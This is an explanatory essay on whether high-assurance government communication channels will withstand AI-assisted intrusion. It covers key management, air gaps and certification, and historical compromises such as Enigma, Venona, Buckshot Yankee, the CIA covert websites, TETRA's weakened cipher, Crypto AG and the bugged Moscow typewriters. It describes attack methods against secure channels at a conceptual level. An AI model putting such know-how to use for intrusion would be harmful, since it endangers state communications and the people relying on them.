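# Will high-assurance government communications hold against AI-assisted intrusion?

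## What makes a government channel high-assurance

A high-assurance channel is a communication system that a government has built and approved to protect classified messages against a well-resourced state. Embassies use such channels to report on negotiations, and military headquarters use them to send orders. The channels rely mainly on encryption, supported by isolated networks, shielded equipment, guarded rooms, and rules about who may make or handle the equipment. Adversaries have still read many of these channels, some for years. AI-assisted intrusion, meaning a break-in in which an AI system does a substantial part of the work that human operators used to do, has made it harder to tell whether today's channels will stay secure.

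The Committee on National Security Systems (2015), the US body that writes common rules for such networks, defines "assurance" in its glossary as the grounds for confidence that a system's security controls are effective. Approval to operate is a separate management decision that explicitly accepts the remaining risk. An official can therefore approve a weak channel in good faith if the grounds for confidence were poor.

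US law calls networks that carry classified information or are critical to military and intelligence work "national security systems". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, sets the cryptographic rules for all of them. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) includes GPS, weapon systems and NIPRNet, the Pentagon's main unclassified network, in this category.

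### The path of a classified message

When a diplomat at a US embassy sends a Secret telegram to Washington, its first protection is its classification label. Under the 2012 edition of the State Department's *TAGS/Terms Handbook*, a telegram takes the highest classification of any of its portions, and the department's ordinary telegram system does not carry Top Secret. The label determines which network may carry the telegram, so a mislabeled telegram gets the wrong protection, however good the encryption is.

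The diplomat also needs permission to use the system. The State Department's *Classified Automated Information Systems* (2002) required at least a Secret clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a "need to know" tied to the person's duties. Need to know is supposed to limit what cleared users can see, and how much one disloyal employee can take depends largely on how strictly the network enforces that limit.

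High assurance also depends on the room where the channel is used. For the most sensitive intelligence, the US uses Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), rooms designed to keep outsiders from seeing or overhearing the work. Access to them appears to be a bottleneck, since in September the Pentagon announced about 50 mobile SCIFs to open classified work to more participants (Department of War, 2026).

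Screens and cables give off faint signals that vary with the data passing through them. These signals can pass through walls, and a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to recover some of the data. TEMPEST is the US name for the study and control of these emissions. A related practice separates "RED" equipment, which handles unencrypted secrets, from "BLACK" equipment, which handles encrypted or harmless data. Without that separation, readable text could leak onto a wire that leaves the building.

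An encryption device sits on the border between the two. Much classified traffic relies on symmetric encryption, in which both ends hold the same secret key, so somebody has to get the key to both. In the US, an NSA-led system does this. According to the Marine Corps' *Key Management Infrastructure*, the system generates, distributes and accounts for keys, and staff load them into the encryption equipment from standard "fill devices". DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes the system as having core sites at NSA and client stations around the world.

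Army manager Kevin Walsh recalled that someone used to have to drive cryptographic keys to each unit, or the unit had to send for them, "even in combat zones" (Iriarte, 2015, *Army units order cryptographic keys via a secure network*). By 2015, units could order keys from a web storefront and receive them over the network. This removed many couriers, whom an adversary can bribe or capture, but it made security depend more on the machines that issue the keys and the people who run them. An unencrypted key is classified at the same level as the data it protects, because anyone who has the key can decrypt the data.

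Our diplomat's telegram travels over ClassNet, the State Department's Secret-level network. The State Department's *Classification of Web Based Documents* (2007) described ClassNet as having no connection to the internet but as linked to SIPRNet, the military's Secret-level network. A protected system with no network connection to the internet is usually called air-gapped. The Committee on National Security Systems defines an air gap more strictly, as an interface with no physical connection, where data crosses only by hand and under human control. Many classified networks would not meet that definition, because their encrypted traffic shares lines with other traffic. Isolation from the internet also doesn't separate ClassNet from SIPRNet, and an intruder or a disloyal user who is already on one classified network may find a path to another.

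Some information still has to cross the gap. Software updates and open-source reporting go into classified networks, and releasable summaries come out. Cross-domain devices control what may pass. Bachicha, who leads work on them at Sandia National Laboratories, lists two ways to move data across. One is the data diode, hardware that lets data flow in only one direction, and the other is "sneakernet", a person carrying a disk. A diode pointing into a classified network keeps secrets from flowing out through it but doesn't by itself stop a malicious file from coming in, so cross-domain devices also need filters.

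The US treats such crossings as prime targets. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* sets their security requirements, oversees their testing and researches threats to them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's transfer device, *X-ARBITOR*, went through months of laboratory assessment before that office put it on its approved list. But demand for connections keeps growing. In its *Statement for the Record*, DISA, the Pentagon's network agency, promised Congress a new coalition network able to carry information up to Secret, with the first live service due by January 2027.

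### Certified equipment and nested tunnels

The United States has traditionally trusted "Type 1" encryption devices, which NSA has certified for classified information. *NSA approved product*, an entry from the US standards institute NIST, adds that makers develop such equipment under NSA's own processes, with algorithms NSA has approved. Those algorithms come in two families, one classified and one public, according to *What is NSA Type 1 Encryption?* (2021), by the defence-electronics maker Curtiss-Wright. Examiners' other checks include tamper resistance, stray emissions and the security of manufacture and distribution, according to Fandom's *Type 1 product*, a volunteer-written wiki page and so a weaker source. Supplier vetting is part of that last check, because someone could compromise even a perfectly designed device by altering it between the factory and the embassy.

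Certification of this kind is slow and produces specialised hardware. NSA therefore runs an alternative built from commercial products, which agency policy makes the first option to consider, according to NSA's *Commercial Solutions for Classified*. For traffic between sites, NSA's *Capability Packages*, updated in March 2026, call for "two nested, independent encryption tunnels". One device encrypts the message, and a second encrypts the result before it crosses the untrusted network. NSA also accepts two layers of commercial products for stored data up to Top Secret.

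The argument for this design depends on the two layers being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer has a 1% chance of containing a flaw the adversary can use this year. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both layers fail is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. But if half of each layer's risk comes from something they share, such as a software library or an administrator who configures both, the chance that both fail rises to about one in 200. That is fifty times higher, even though neither layer is weaker on its own. Outsiders cannot judge how close real systems come to either figure, because the risk assessment that accompanies each package is classified.

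Ordinary commercial certification alone is not enough for either route. The guide *CNSA 2.0* (2026) explains that systems in this category need "NSA-approved" solutions, a stricter requirement than the federal validation many commercial encryption products have, because it also covers correct configuration. From January 2027, new purchases must also support post-quantum cryptography, which uses public-key methods designed to resist quantum computers.

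A product for protecting EU classified information needs approval from the member state that produces it and then a separate evaluation by a qualified authority in another member state. The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026) has 59 entries at three strength levels, 16 of them at the highest, which covers material up to EU Secret. Germany's information-security office was one of the two evaluators for 15 of those 16 products, so the second evaluation comes from a small group of authorities. The oldest of the 16, a telephone-line encryptor, received its approval in 2004 and 2005. Because equipment stays in use for a long time, a judgement about what an attacker can do may have to hold for just as long.

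### Three tiers of official communication

Government communications fall into three tiers with very different protections, but news reports often describe a breach of any tier as a breach of "secure" or "classified" communications.

The first group consists of accredited classified networks, namely ClassNet, SIPRNet and their Top Secret counterparts. They have the protections described above, though accreditation does not guarantee that every one is present. BuzzFeed News' *Years After Manning Leaks, State Department Cable System Lacks Basic Security* reported, based on internal documents and unnamed project workers, that the department's telegram system had run for four years without basic technical safeguards, despite warnings. The anonymous testimony deserves some caution, but the documents make the report hard to dismiss.

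The second tier is official unclassified systems. The State Department's *5 FAM 870* describes one of these, OpenNet, as the department's "Sensitive but Unclassified" network, with ordinary office software, email and internet access. Much government work happens at this level, including scheduling, drafting and candid remarks about foreign counterparts. The Chinese group Storm-0558 broke into this tier in 2023 and read US officials' cloud email. Such a breach can do serious damage without showing whether the classified networks held. The labels can easily mislead, because a network such as NIPRNet is legally a national security system but is also unclassified.

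The third tier consists of commercial services that officials use, with or without permission, such as WhatsApp and Signal. Guidance from the State Department (2020) barred the web versions of WhatsApp and Telegram from both OpenNet and ClassNet, but exempted government-issued phones from that ban. The best-known case of officials using such a service came in March 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2025) recounts that specific details of US strikes in Yemen appeared in a Signal group chat about two hours before the attack. Nobody had to break Signal's encryption to expose them, because a journalist was in the group and the app delivered the messages to every member. Signal lacked the other protections of a classified channel, including a check on whether each recipient had a clearance.

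### Three ways a channel fails

A supply-chain compromise is an attack through a maker, update, service provider or delivery route that the victim trusts. The Committee on National Security Systems defines the attack narrowly, with a definition centred on implants or weaknesses inserted before installation. Its broader definition of supply-chain risk covers design, manufacture, distribution, operation and maintenance. The broader definition fits past attacks better, because equipment that is uncompromised on arrival can still receive a compromised update years later.

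An insider misuses access that it was legitimately given. Traditionally this meant a clerk or an administrator, but the definition now has to include software agents, since organisations have begun giving AI systems their own accounts and permissions.

The third failure is in the defender's own reasoning. Every protection relies on an effort assumption, which is a belief about how much work, money or risk an adversary will accept. A defender who relies on a lock assumes that burglars will not bring a crane, and one who relies on an air gap assumes that nobody will go to the trouble of getting a person or a disk across it. Such assumptions may fail against what the Committee calls an "advanced persistent threat", the most capable kind of attacker, which it describes as pursuing its aims repeatedly over a long period and adapting to the defender's resistance.

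Real cases can fit more than one category. A bribed engineer at an encryption company is an insider to the company and a supply-chain compromise to its customers, who may also have assumed that no government would bribe one. A useful way to classify such cases is by whether the misplaced trust was in a product, in someone with access, or in an estimate of the adversary.

### A work factor and what it leaves out

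Cryptographers can put a number on one kind of effort. The work factor is the number of steps an attacker needs to break a protection by the best method known. For a sound symmetric cipher with a 128-bit key, the best practical method is close to plain guessing. There are 2^128 possible keys, and on average the attacker finds the right one after trying half of them:

2^127 ≈ 1.7 × 10^38 guesses

At a billion billion guesses a second, finding a 128-bit key by brute force would take an average of roughly 5.4 trillion years, almost 400 times the age of the universe. A million machines, each a million times faster, would still need more than five years. US national security systems must use 256-bit keys, which multiply the work by 2^128.

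The figure is correct, but a sensible adversary would never attempt the attack it describes. It applies only if every key is equally likely and the attacker does not already have the key. If a faulty or sabotaged generator can produce only 2^40 different keys, the same machine finds the right one in about a millionth of a second, and the encrypted traffic may still look normal. An attacker who copies the key from a fill device, or pays the person who keeps it, does not need to guess. Neither does an intruder on the diplomat's computer, who can read the text before it is encrypted.

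Keeping the key secret does not hide the metadata, the record of who contacted whom, when and from where. A sudden burst of messages between a capital and one embassy can be informative even if an adversary cannot read them. The adversary can also record encrypted traffic today and keep it until a key leaks or a better decryption method appears, a practice known as "store now, decrypt later".

So the figure of five trillion years applies to only one route of attack among many, and the others have no comparable number. Nobody can calculate the work factor for subverting a loyal employee, for example. Defenders have to estimate it from patchy experience.

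### How compromises become public

Governments rarely announce that someone has been reading their secret messages. Outsiders learn of it from opened archives, defectors, leaks or official inquiries, sometimes decades later. Britain kept its wartime reading of Germany's Enigma traffic secret until the 1970s, nearly thirty years after the war. An agency that reads a foreign channel keeps quiet because it would lose the channel if the target found out, and because the same methods may still be working against others. The victim may also stay silent out of embarrassment or reluctance to confirm which stolen messages are real. The 2010 WikiLeaks release of US diplomatic cables was unusual because the files were published, whereas a spy copying them for a foreign service would have kept the theft secret.

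The record is therefore skewed. Insiders are probably over-represented relative to the damage they cause, because their trials produce witnesses and exhibits, while a mathematical break leaves no one to put on trial. Old equipment is also over-represented, because secrecy about it has had time to lapse. Undetected breaches are missing, and their number is unknown.

Successful defences are missing from the public record too. A channel that has resisted every attempt for thirty years causes no scandal or inquiry. If its owners noticed the attempts, they have good reason not to describe them, since an account of a failed attack would help the next attacker. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process* (2026) also keeps the list of special-purpose encryption products classified and forbids public disclosure of products with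 interim approval, so outsiders cannot count the devices in service or work out what fraction of them has failed.

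## Case histories of underestimated adversary effort

In five well-known cases, defenders misjudged how hard an adversary would work or how much work it needed to do. Three involved a state's most sensitive traffic. The other two, a set of CIA websites and the TETRA radio standard, had weaker protection, though informants and police officers depended on them for their safety.

### Enigma

Enigma was the portable cipher machine that German forces used for their radio traffic before and during the Second World War. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped letters in pairs, and through three wired wheels called rotors. A reflector then sent the current back by a different route to light up a letter of ciphertext. At least one rotor turned with every key press, so the same letter came out differently each time. Sender and receiver had to set up their machines identically.

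Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, an NSA history, counts the ways to do this. In the common army set-up, the operator placed three of five rotors in order, turned each to one of 26 positions and plugged in ten cables:

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 settings

Miller's own total is about 10^23, because it includes the adjustable rings that controlled when the rotors turned. For an adversary who knew nothing about the internal wiring, the total would be about 3 × 10^114, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

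Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* reports that Enigma's German manufacturer advertised the machine with similar statistics in the 1920s. Miller quotes a German cryptographer who analysed the question and judged the system "virtually incapable of solution", provided the keys reached users properly.

But the number of settings is only an upper limit on the attacker's work. A cipher that replaces each letter with another, using the same replacements throughout, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26, which is 2.5 million times as many as Enigma's 1.6 × 10^20. People solve such ciphers by hand, because the most common symbol in the ciphertext probably stands for E.

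Nearly all of Enigma's possible settings came from the plugboard, which stayed the same throughout a message. *How to crack enigma* (2022) explains how the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski found a way to solve the rotors and the plugboard separately in December 1932. When a solver can separate two parts of a key, the work on each part adds instead of multiplying. The German army had only three rotors at the time, which left 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 rotor settings to test. Rejewski also benefited from Enigma keys sold by the spy Hans-Thilo Schmidt.

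According to Copeland's *Enigma*, only a handful of people in Britain were working on Enigma shortly before the war. The codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park later employed about 11,000. Its best-known machine, the bombe, did the work of 36 Enigmas. It tested rotor settings against a guessed piece of the message and ruled out wrong ones without trying every plugboard arrangement.

A report by people who used the bombe, reproduced by Codes and Ciphers, describes the work of finding an Enigma key without it. Each person in the British Isles would have to try 3 million possibilities for each rotor setting, and would spend their whole life on one key. For 50 million people, that makes 150 trillion possibilities, which matches the number of plugboard settings. The Germans were right that nobody could do this much work, but the British could find the key without trying every setting.

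German experts investigated the security of their ciphers many times during the war and certified them as secure every time, according to the Cambridge University Press summary of Ratcliff's book. Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered several of these investigations. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* recounts that the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents when decrypts helped the British sink the battleship *Bismarck*, and credited British radar when convoys steered around the U-boats. Both explanations were reasonable. But someone who starts out certain that a cipher is unbreakable will always think a spy more likely than a broken cipher, so further evidence of leaks never counts against the cipher.

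The organisation of German intelligence made this worse. Publishers Weekly's *Delusions of Intelligence*, a review of Ratcliff's book, describes rival agencies that were increasingly unwilling to share even basic information, so probably few investigators saw the whole pattern. The British made the same mistake, so German arrogance is a poor explanation. They kept using Naval Cypher No. 3 to manage the Atlantic convoys long after the Germans had broken it. StrategyPage's *Book Review* attributes the mistake partly to the money and years of work that both sides had invested in their systems.

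The Allies read Enigma traffic, with interruptions, from the first Polish break until the end of the war. The British government admitted it in 1974.

### Venona

The Soviet Union protected its wartime diplomatic and intelligence telegrams with a provably secure method. A clerk turned the message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a "one-time pad", a set of pages that only the sender and receiver held. The clerk added each pair of digits without carrying, so 7 + 5 gave 2.

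If the digits are truly random and nobody uses a page twice, even an eavesdropper with unlimited time and computers learns nothing about the message except its length. For any ciphertext and any possible message of that length, exactly one page of digits would turn one into the other, and every page is equally likely.

The guarantee disappears if two messages, m₁ and m₂, use the same page k. Subtracting one ciphertext from the other removes the page:

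c₁ − c₂ = (m₁ + k) − (m₂ + k) = m₁ − m₂

As an invented example, suppose the two code groups are 2714 and 5390, and the page supplies 9052 both times. The ciphertexts are 1766 and 4342. Their difference is 7424, which is also the difference between the original groups. An analyst who guesses part of one message can work out the matching part of the other, and a wrong guess will usually produce nonsense.

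Soviet producers duplicated some one-time pad pages. Hatch (2022) suggests in *Venona* that they did so under wartime pressure as German armies approached Moscow, though the reason isn't certain. They spread the duplicates around so that their own users wouldn't notice. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing, because a collection of 10,000 messages contains about 50 million pairs and an analyst doesn't know in advance which pairs share a page. Anyone in Moscow who thought the risk acceptable must have assumed that no adversary would search through them.

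NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) recounts that the US Army had been collecting Soviet telegrams since 1939 without studying them. On 1 February 1943 Gene Grabeel, who had been a schoolteacher only weeks earlier, began the project later named Venona. That autumn Lieutenant Richard Hallock, an archaeologist in peacetime, found the first weakness in the Soviet trade messages. KGB messages took longer because the analysts had to remove the one-time pad's digits and then reconstruct a codebook they had never seen. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a two-year-old KGB message that listed leading scientists on the atomic bomb project.

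The analysts' success depended on how many pages the Soviets had duplicated. They could read 1.8% of the KGB's New York to Moscow telegrams from 1942, 15% from 1943 and 49% from 1944. Some passages remain blank in the published translations because the Soviets used those pages only once, as the system required. NSA marks these passages "unrecoverable", since no amount of further work would reveal them.

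The KGB learned of the American effort early, and from 1945 it had an agent, Bill Weisband, inside the codebreaking centre. But the Soviets couldn't take back telegrams that the Americans had already recorded. Venona is therefore an early case of "store now, decrypt later", and it shows that the delay can be long. The analysts never read a message in real time, yet their translations helped expose the atomic spies Klaus Fuchs and Julius Rosenberg. The programme ran until 1 October 1980 and produced about 3,000 translations, including 39 first-time translations in its final phase. US intelligence began publishing them in July 1995, according to *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996).

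### Operation Buckshot Yankee

In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, reached classified US military networks that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, later said that until that point "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated", according to an account on the site of CHDS, a US school for homeland-security officials. According to the same account, someone in the Middle East had used a thumb drive to move data from the unclassified network to the classified one.

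According to Lynn, as reported in IT Pro's *Infected USB caused biggest US military breach ever*, a foreign intelligence agency put the code on a flash drive. Someone plugged the drive into a laptop at a US base in the region, and the code spread undetected through a network run by US Central Command. Lynn called the result a "digital beachhead" from which data "could be transferred to servers under foreign control", as quoted by the Associated Press (2010). This describes what the code made possible, but doesn't establish that any classified file left the network. On an isolated network, a stolen file would also have needed a way out, perhaps on another drive.

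The worm was fairly simple. "It isn't the most capable threat, but that's the point," Lynn told reporters, according to Route Fifty's *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (2010). The adversary also didn't need to send an agent into a guarded base, because staff there already carried data across the air gap as part of their jobs. The adversary only had to get a file onto a device that one of them would plug in.

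Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* reports that some people close to the case questioned whether a foreign agency was responsible. If they were right, the air gap's failure was even worse, because the worm crossed it without anyone targeting the classified side.

Public accounts date both the infection and its discovery to 2008, which suggests that the worm went unnoticed for less than a year. Wired's Danger Room blog reported the incident that November. Official confirmation came only with Lynn's article in August 2010, according to NDTV's *How spy used flash drive to infect US military computers*. The Pentagon's own press service called the incident "a significant compromise" of the classified networks (Daniel, 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). The clean-up was called Operation Buckshot Yankee. The Pentagon banned flash drives early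 on but later modified the ban, presumably because people still had to move data between networks.

### The CIA's covert websites

An informant in a hostile country needs a disguised way to contact the CIA. This was especially difficult in Iran, where the US has had no diplomatic presence since the 1979 embassy seizure and CIA officers usually had to meet informants abroad. For contact between meetings, the agency hid messaging tools inside ordinary-looking websites about news, sport and hobbies. For a Reuters investigation, Schectman and Sharafedin (2022) interviewed Gholamreza Hosseini, an Iranian engineer who had used a Persian-language football site.

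Using the site was enough to incriminate someone in Tehran, even if the messages were encrypted, so the channel also had to hide its metadata. It could do so only as long as nobody recognised the site.

The CIA assumed that an adversary might eventually find one of the websites it gave informants. Two former officials told Schectman and Sharafedin that the agency gave each site to a single informant, to limit the damage if that person was caught. This works only if an adversary can't use one site to find the others. But the CIA had mass-produced the sites with similar code and often bought hosting in bulk, so many had consecutive internet addresses. The separation was weaker than it looked, as it is when two encryption layers contain the same flawed software. Once Iranian officers had a list of sites, they could watch who visited.

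Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications system* (2022) reports that researchers at the University of Toronto group, starting from Hosseini's site and using only public material, identified 885 sites in at least 29 languages. They concluded that "a motivated amateur sleuth" could have mapped the network while it was online. Schectman and Sharafedin give a lower count, more than 350. Both figures draw on work by the same analyst, Bill Marczak, so the gap probably reflects different stages of the search or different criteria. Citizen Lab had the advantage of knowing that its first site belonged to the CIA, but it was working from archives years after the sites had closed, while Iran and China could have examined them live.

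Most of the sites were active at various times between 2004 and 2013. Iran arrested Hosseini in late 2010, and more than two dozen CIA sources in China reportedly died in 2011 and 2012. According to former US officials, the CIA wasn't fully aware of the compromise until 2013, after many agents had gone missing. Yahoo News made the failure public in 2018.

It is unclear how many of these losses came from the websites. Some US officials seemed to put much of the blame on Jerry Lee, a CIA officer who betrayed the agency, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The CIA's hypocrisy on 'sources and methods'* (2022). Both explanations could be true, since a traitor or a captured informant might have revealed the first site. Citizen Lab has strong evidence of how exposed the network was, but much weaker evidence of what caused any particular arrest.

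The CIA had never considered the system safe enough for its best sources, who received custom-made tools. One former officer said that the websites were for people "viewed as not worth the investment of advanced tradecraft". The CIA was matching each informant's protection to that informant's value. But finding one site led Iran to many others, so it was worth much more to Iran than one informant. The CIA should have expected an effort proportionate to the value of the whole network.

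### TETRA police and military radio

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) adopted the TETRA radio standard in 1995. *TETRA:BURST*, the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue's account of its own research, reports that police forces, emergency services, militaries, railways and power companies use TETRA in more than 100 countries. ETSI kept the encryption algorithms secret and shared them only under strict non-disclosure agreements. Cryptographers have long advised against this, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except the key.

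The firm's researchers recovered the algorithms from a radio that anyone could buy. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, presented the first public in-depth analysis and reported five serious vulnerabilities. The worst for confidentiality was in TEA1, a cipher for general use worldwide, whose users include infrastructure operators and some police and military forces outside Europe. Its key is 80 bits long, but the cipher compresses it to 32 bits before encrypting anything:

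2^80 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 keys, reduced to 2^32 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9

The weakness in TETRA's encryption cuts the attacker's work by a factor of about 280 trillion. Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* reports that the researchers could find a key in less than a minute on a standard laptop.

Zetter interviewed Brian Murgatroyd, who chaired the ETSI body responsible for TETRA. He confirmed that the effective key length was 32 bits and said that export-control rules had required it, but he rejected the word "backdoor". He thought that 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier, because computing power doubles every 18 months. But that rate gives a speed-up of only about 100,000 over 25 years, so a search that takes one minute now would have taken about ten weeks on one laptop then. A state with a hundred such laptops would have needed less than a day.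 Midnight Blue showed that the attack was feasible then by running it on a laptop from 1998.

ETSI's spokeswoman told Zetter that vendors knew about the reduction. The US government apparently knew too, but many of the customers were probably the last to find out. A leaked 2006 diplomatic cable about a proposed export of TETRA equipment to Iran described the encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023). Meijer and colleagues list Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of rigged cipher machines, among the precedents. They also point out that a hostile intelligence service could have stolen the TETRA specification, while law-abiding academics could not study it.

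Meijer and colleagues found that outsiders could have identified one of the most severe flaws in TETRA without seeing its secret algorithms. They speculate that TETRA's closed nature discouraged such research.

The weakness in TEA1 existed for more than 25 years before the researchers published it. It is unknown whether anyone exploited it. Midnight Blue has no hard evidence of real attacks, and Murgatroyd knew of none, but an eavesdropper who only records radio traffic and decrypts it leaves no trace.

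Midnight Blue and ETSI both recommended adding end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects a message from one radio to the other. In 2025 Midnight Blue examined one such product in a Sepura radio. Bokslag (2025) reported that one version cuts its 128-bit key to 56 bits, and that an attacker could insert false voice traffic into protected channels. Breaking a 56-bit key takes about 17 million times as many guesses as breaking a 32-bit key, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days.

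heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reports that the 56-bit reduction also appears to come from export controls, and that customers did not get a clear explanation of it. A WIRED report quoted in Schneier's (2025) *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* says it isn't clear who uses the weakened version or whether they know it is weakened. A customer outside Europe could therefore have followed the advice to buy a second layer and ended up with two layers that were weak for the same reason.

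*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* notes that ETSI introduced replacement ciphers in 2022 and at first planned to keep them secret too, but made them public in 2024. A talk description published by the German hacker association CCC puts the effective strength of TEA7, TEA1's successor, at 56 bits. That is still weak, but buyers can now learn of the weakness before they rely on the cipher.

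### Mathematics, patience and procedure

The assumptions behind Enigma and TETRA were mainly about mathematics. German cryptographers treated the number of settings as the amount of work an attacker would need, and many TETRA customers believed that an 80-bit key gave 80 bits of protection. Both assumptions could have been checked in advance. Germany could have set its best codebreakers to attack Enigma as hard as the Allies did, and ETSI could have published TEA1.

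The security of both the CIA's websites and the Soviet telegrams decrypted by Venona depended on an adversary's lack of patience. Exposing them meant following one website to hundreds of others, or comparing thousands of old telegrams to find shared key pages. Neither task required a secret breakthrough in computing, and AI may reduce the labour involved in both. An adversary's patience depends on what it hopes to gain, which the Soviet and American services both misjudged.

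Buckshot Yankee was a failure of procedure. The Pentagon assumed that its networks would stay separate even though its own staff carried drives between them in the course of ordinary office work. Venona was also a failure of procedure. A one-time pad is provably secure only if its printers never repeat a page, and under wartime pressure they did. The adversary did not have to cause either lapse.

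## Case histories of compromised equipment and suppliers

Many TETRA buyers did not know that the standard's designers had weakened the encryption. Intelligence services have gone further by buying a manufacturer, altering equipment on its way to an embassy, and changing the code in a vendor's products.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, based in Zug, Switzerland, sold cipher machines to governments that didn't build their own. Its founder, the Swedish engineer Boris Hagelin, had become rich during the Second World War by licensing a field cipher machine to the US Army. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who took part in the press investigation of the company, describes an unwritten agreement in the 1950s under which Hagelin kept American codebreakers informed about his machines and customers. On 12 June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service,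 the BND, became the company's secret owners, each with half the shares. A Liechtenstein law firm concealed their ownership.

More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, though the Soviet Union and China never did, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Some customers received sound encryption, while others received a "readable" version that looked secure but that NSA could break. The company's owners first agreed that NATO members, Sweden and Switzerland could have the sound version, but NSA kept removing countries from that list, including Italy, Spain and Turkey. By 1977 NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. It estimated that without Crypto AG the figure would have been 29% or less.

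Those figures come from the agencies' internal histories, whose writers had reason to be proud of the operation. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight delegation (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation) obtained the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic. But the delegation's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) notes that the history's passages about Switzerland are often imprecise and sometimes wrong.

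Several customers found weaknesses and complained to the company. Italy and Egypt had discovered by 1976 that the encryption in one model was poor. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two visiting company employees how to break another model, and in 1979 the Argentine navy found a flaw in the company's most important product line. Italy, Egypt and Argentina got improved versions, which NSA could still break, though it needed more computing power. Customers who were skilled enough to find a flaw were therefore likely to receive equipment with a flaw that was harder to find.

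A government that suspected its supplier did not necessarily know which other supplier would be safer. After the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina learned that American and British agencies had broken its systems. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician secretly working with its owners. He said that only the old analogue voice scramblers had failed, and Argentina kept buying. Egypt eventually switched to an Austrian manufacturer. According to Crypto Museum, the BND controlled that company too, although it is unclear whether the BND could influence its machines.

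Some of the company's engineers were also suspicious, because managers kept replacing their algorithms with weaker ones from outside. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, put strong encryption into a voice device that the Syrian army used, and the chief executive fired him in March 1977. Frutiger then told the Swiss federal police that the company belonged to German and American intelligence and rigged its exports.

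The Swiss police asked the army's signals office for help. It took until 1982 to obtain a suitable machine from a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. It found that the circuitry didn't match the user documentation, but then turned to the security of Switzerland's own machines.

In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a salesman for Crypto AG, and held him for nine months. Iran may not have arrested him over rigged equipment. Crypto Museum reports that the charges didn't mention it, and that the CIA later thought Iran wanted to trade Bühler for an Iranian held in Switzerland. The BND paid his $1 million bail. The company fired him soon after his return, and he publicly accused it of building back doors into its machines for Germany and the United States.

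The police reopened the matter in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two could describe any manipulation, and the police never established who owned the firm. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that the service told the police it had no evidence of this, while collecting technical details so that it could read foreign messages itself. The service later obtained these details with American consent, so the delegation concluded that Switzerland shared responsibility for what the company did.

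The BND sold its shares to the CIA in June 1994. The intelligence historian Erich Schmidt-Eenboom, quoted in DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*, said the Bühler affair was one of its reasons. The Baltimore Sun published much of the story in December 1995, but the CIA kept the company until 2018. Conclusive evidence came only in February 2020, half a century after the purchase, when ZDF, The Washington Post and Swiss television reported on the internal histories.

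### Project Gunman

The Soviet Union read some American diplomatic documents as embassy staff typed them. Soviet intelligence hid electronic implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the US embassy in Moscow and three at the Leningrad consulate, according to *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history (Maneki, 2012). The first bugged typewriter reached Moscow in October 1976, and nobody found an implant until 23 July 1984.

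A Selectric typewriter prints by turning a ball of characters to a different position for each key. The implant sat inside a metal bar and sensed the movement of the arms that turned the ball. It stored a few characters at a time and sent them by radio to a nearby listening post. It couldn't detect spaces or hyphens, and some characters were ambiguous, but NSA analysts worked out how the Soviets could probably have recovered the text. The embassy's encryption didn't protect against the implant, which captured the text as it was typed, before it was encrypted.

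Soviet intelligence most likely installed the implants while Soviet customs had the IBM typewriters, so the failure was in the delivery route and IBM was not at fault. The Soviet government was more careful with its own typewriters. It forbade its staff to use electric ones for classified work and sent manual ones to its embassies only in diplomatic pouches.

The United States had examined the embassy's typewriters in 1978 and missed the implants. The technician assumed that any modification would involve the power supply, so he X-rayed only the motor and the parts around the switch, but the implants of that period ran on batteries. Inspectors also found an unexplained antenna in the embassy chimney that year, but nobody connected it with the typewriters. Much of the inspectors' detection equipment dated from the 1950s and couldn't recognise the implants' short radio bursts. The Soviets could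 also switch the implants off during an inspection, and they had chosen frequencies close to those of their television stations.

The breakthrough came from an ally that had found a different Soviet implant in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum identifies the ally as France and the equipment as a teleprinter. NSA sent analysts to examine the implant in 1983, and they concluded that a device so expensive to develop was unlikely to be the only one and that the United States would be a more important target than the ally.

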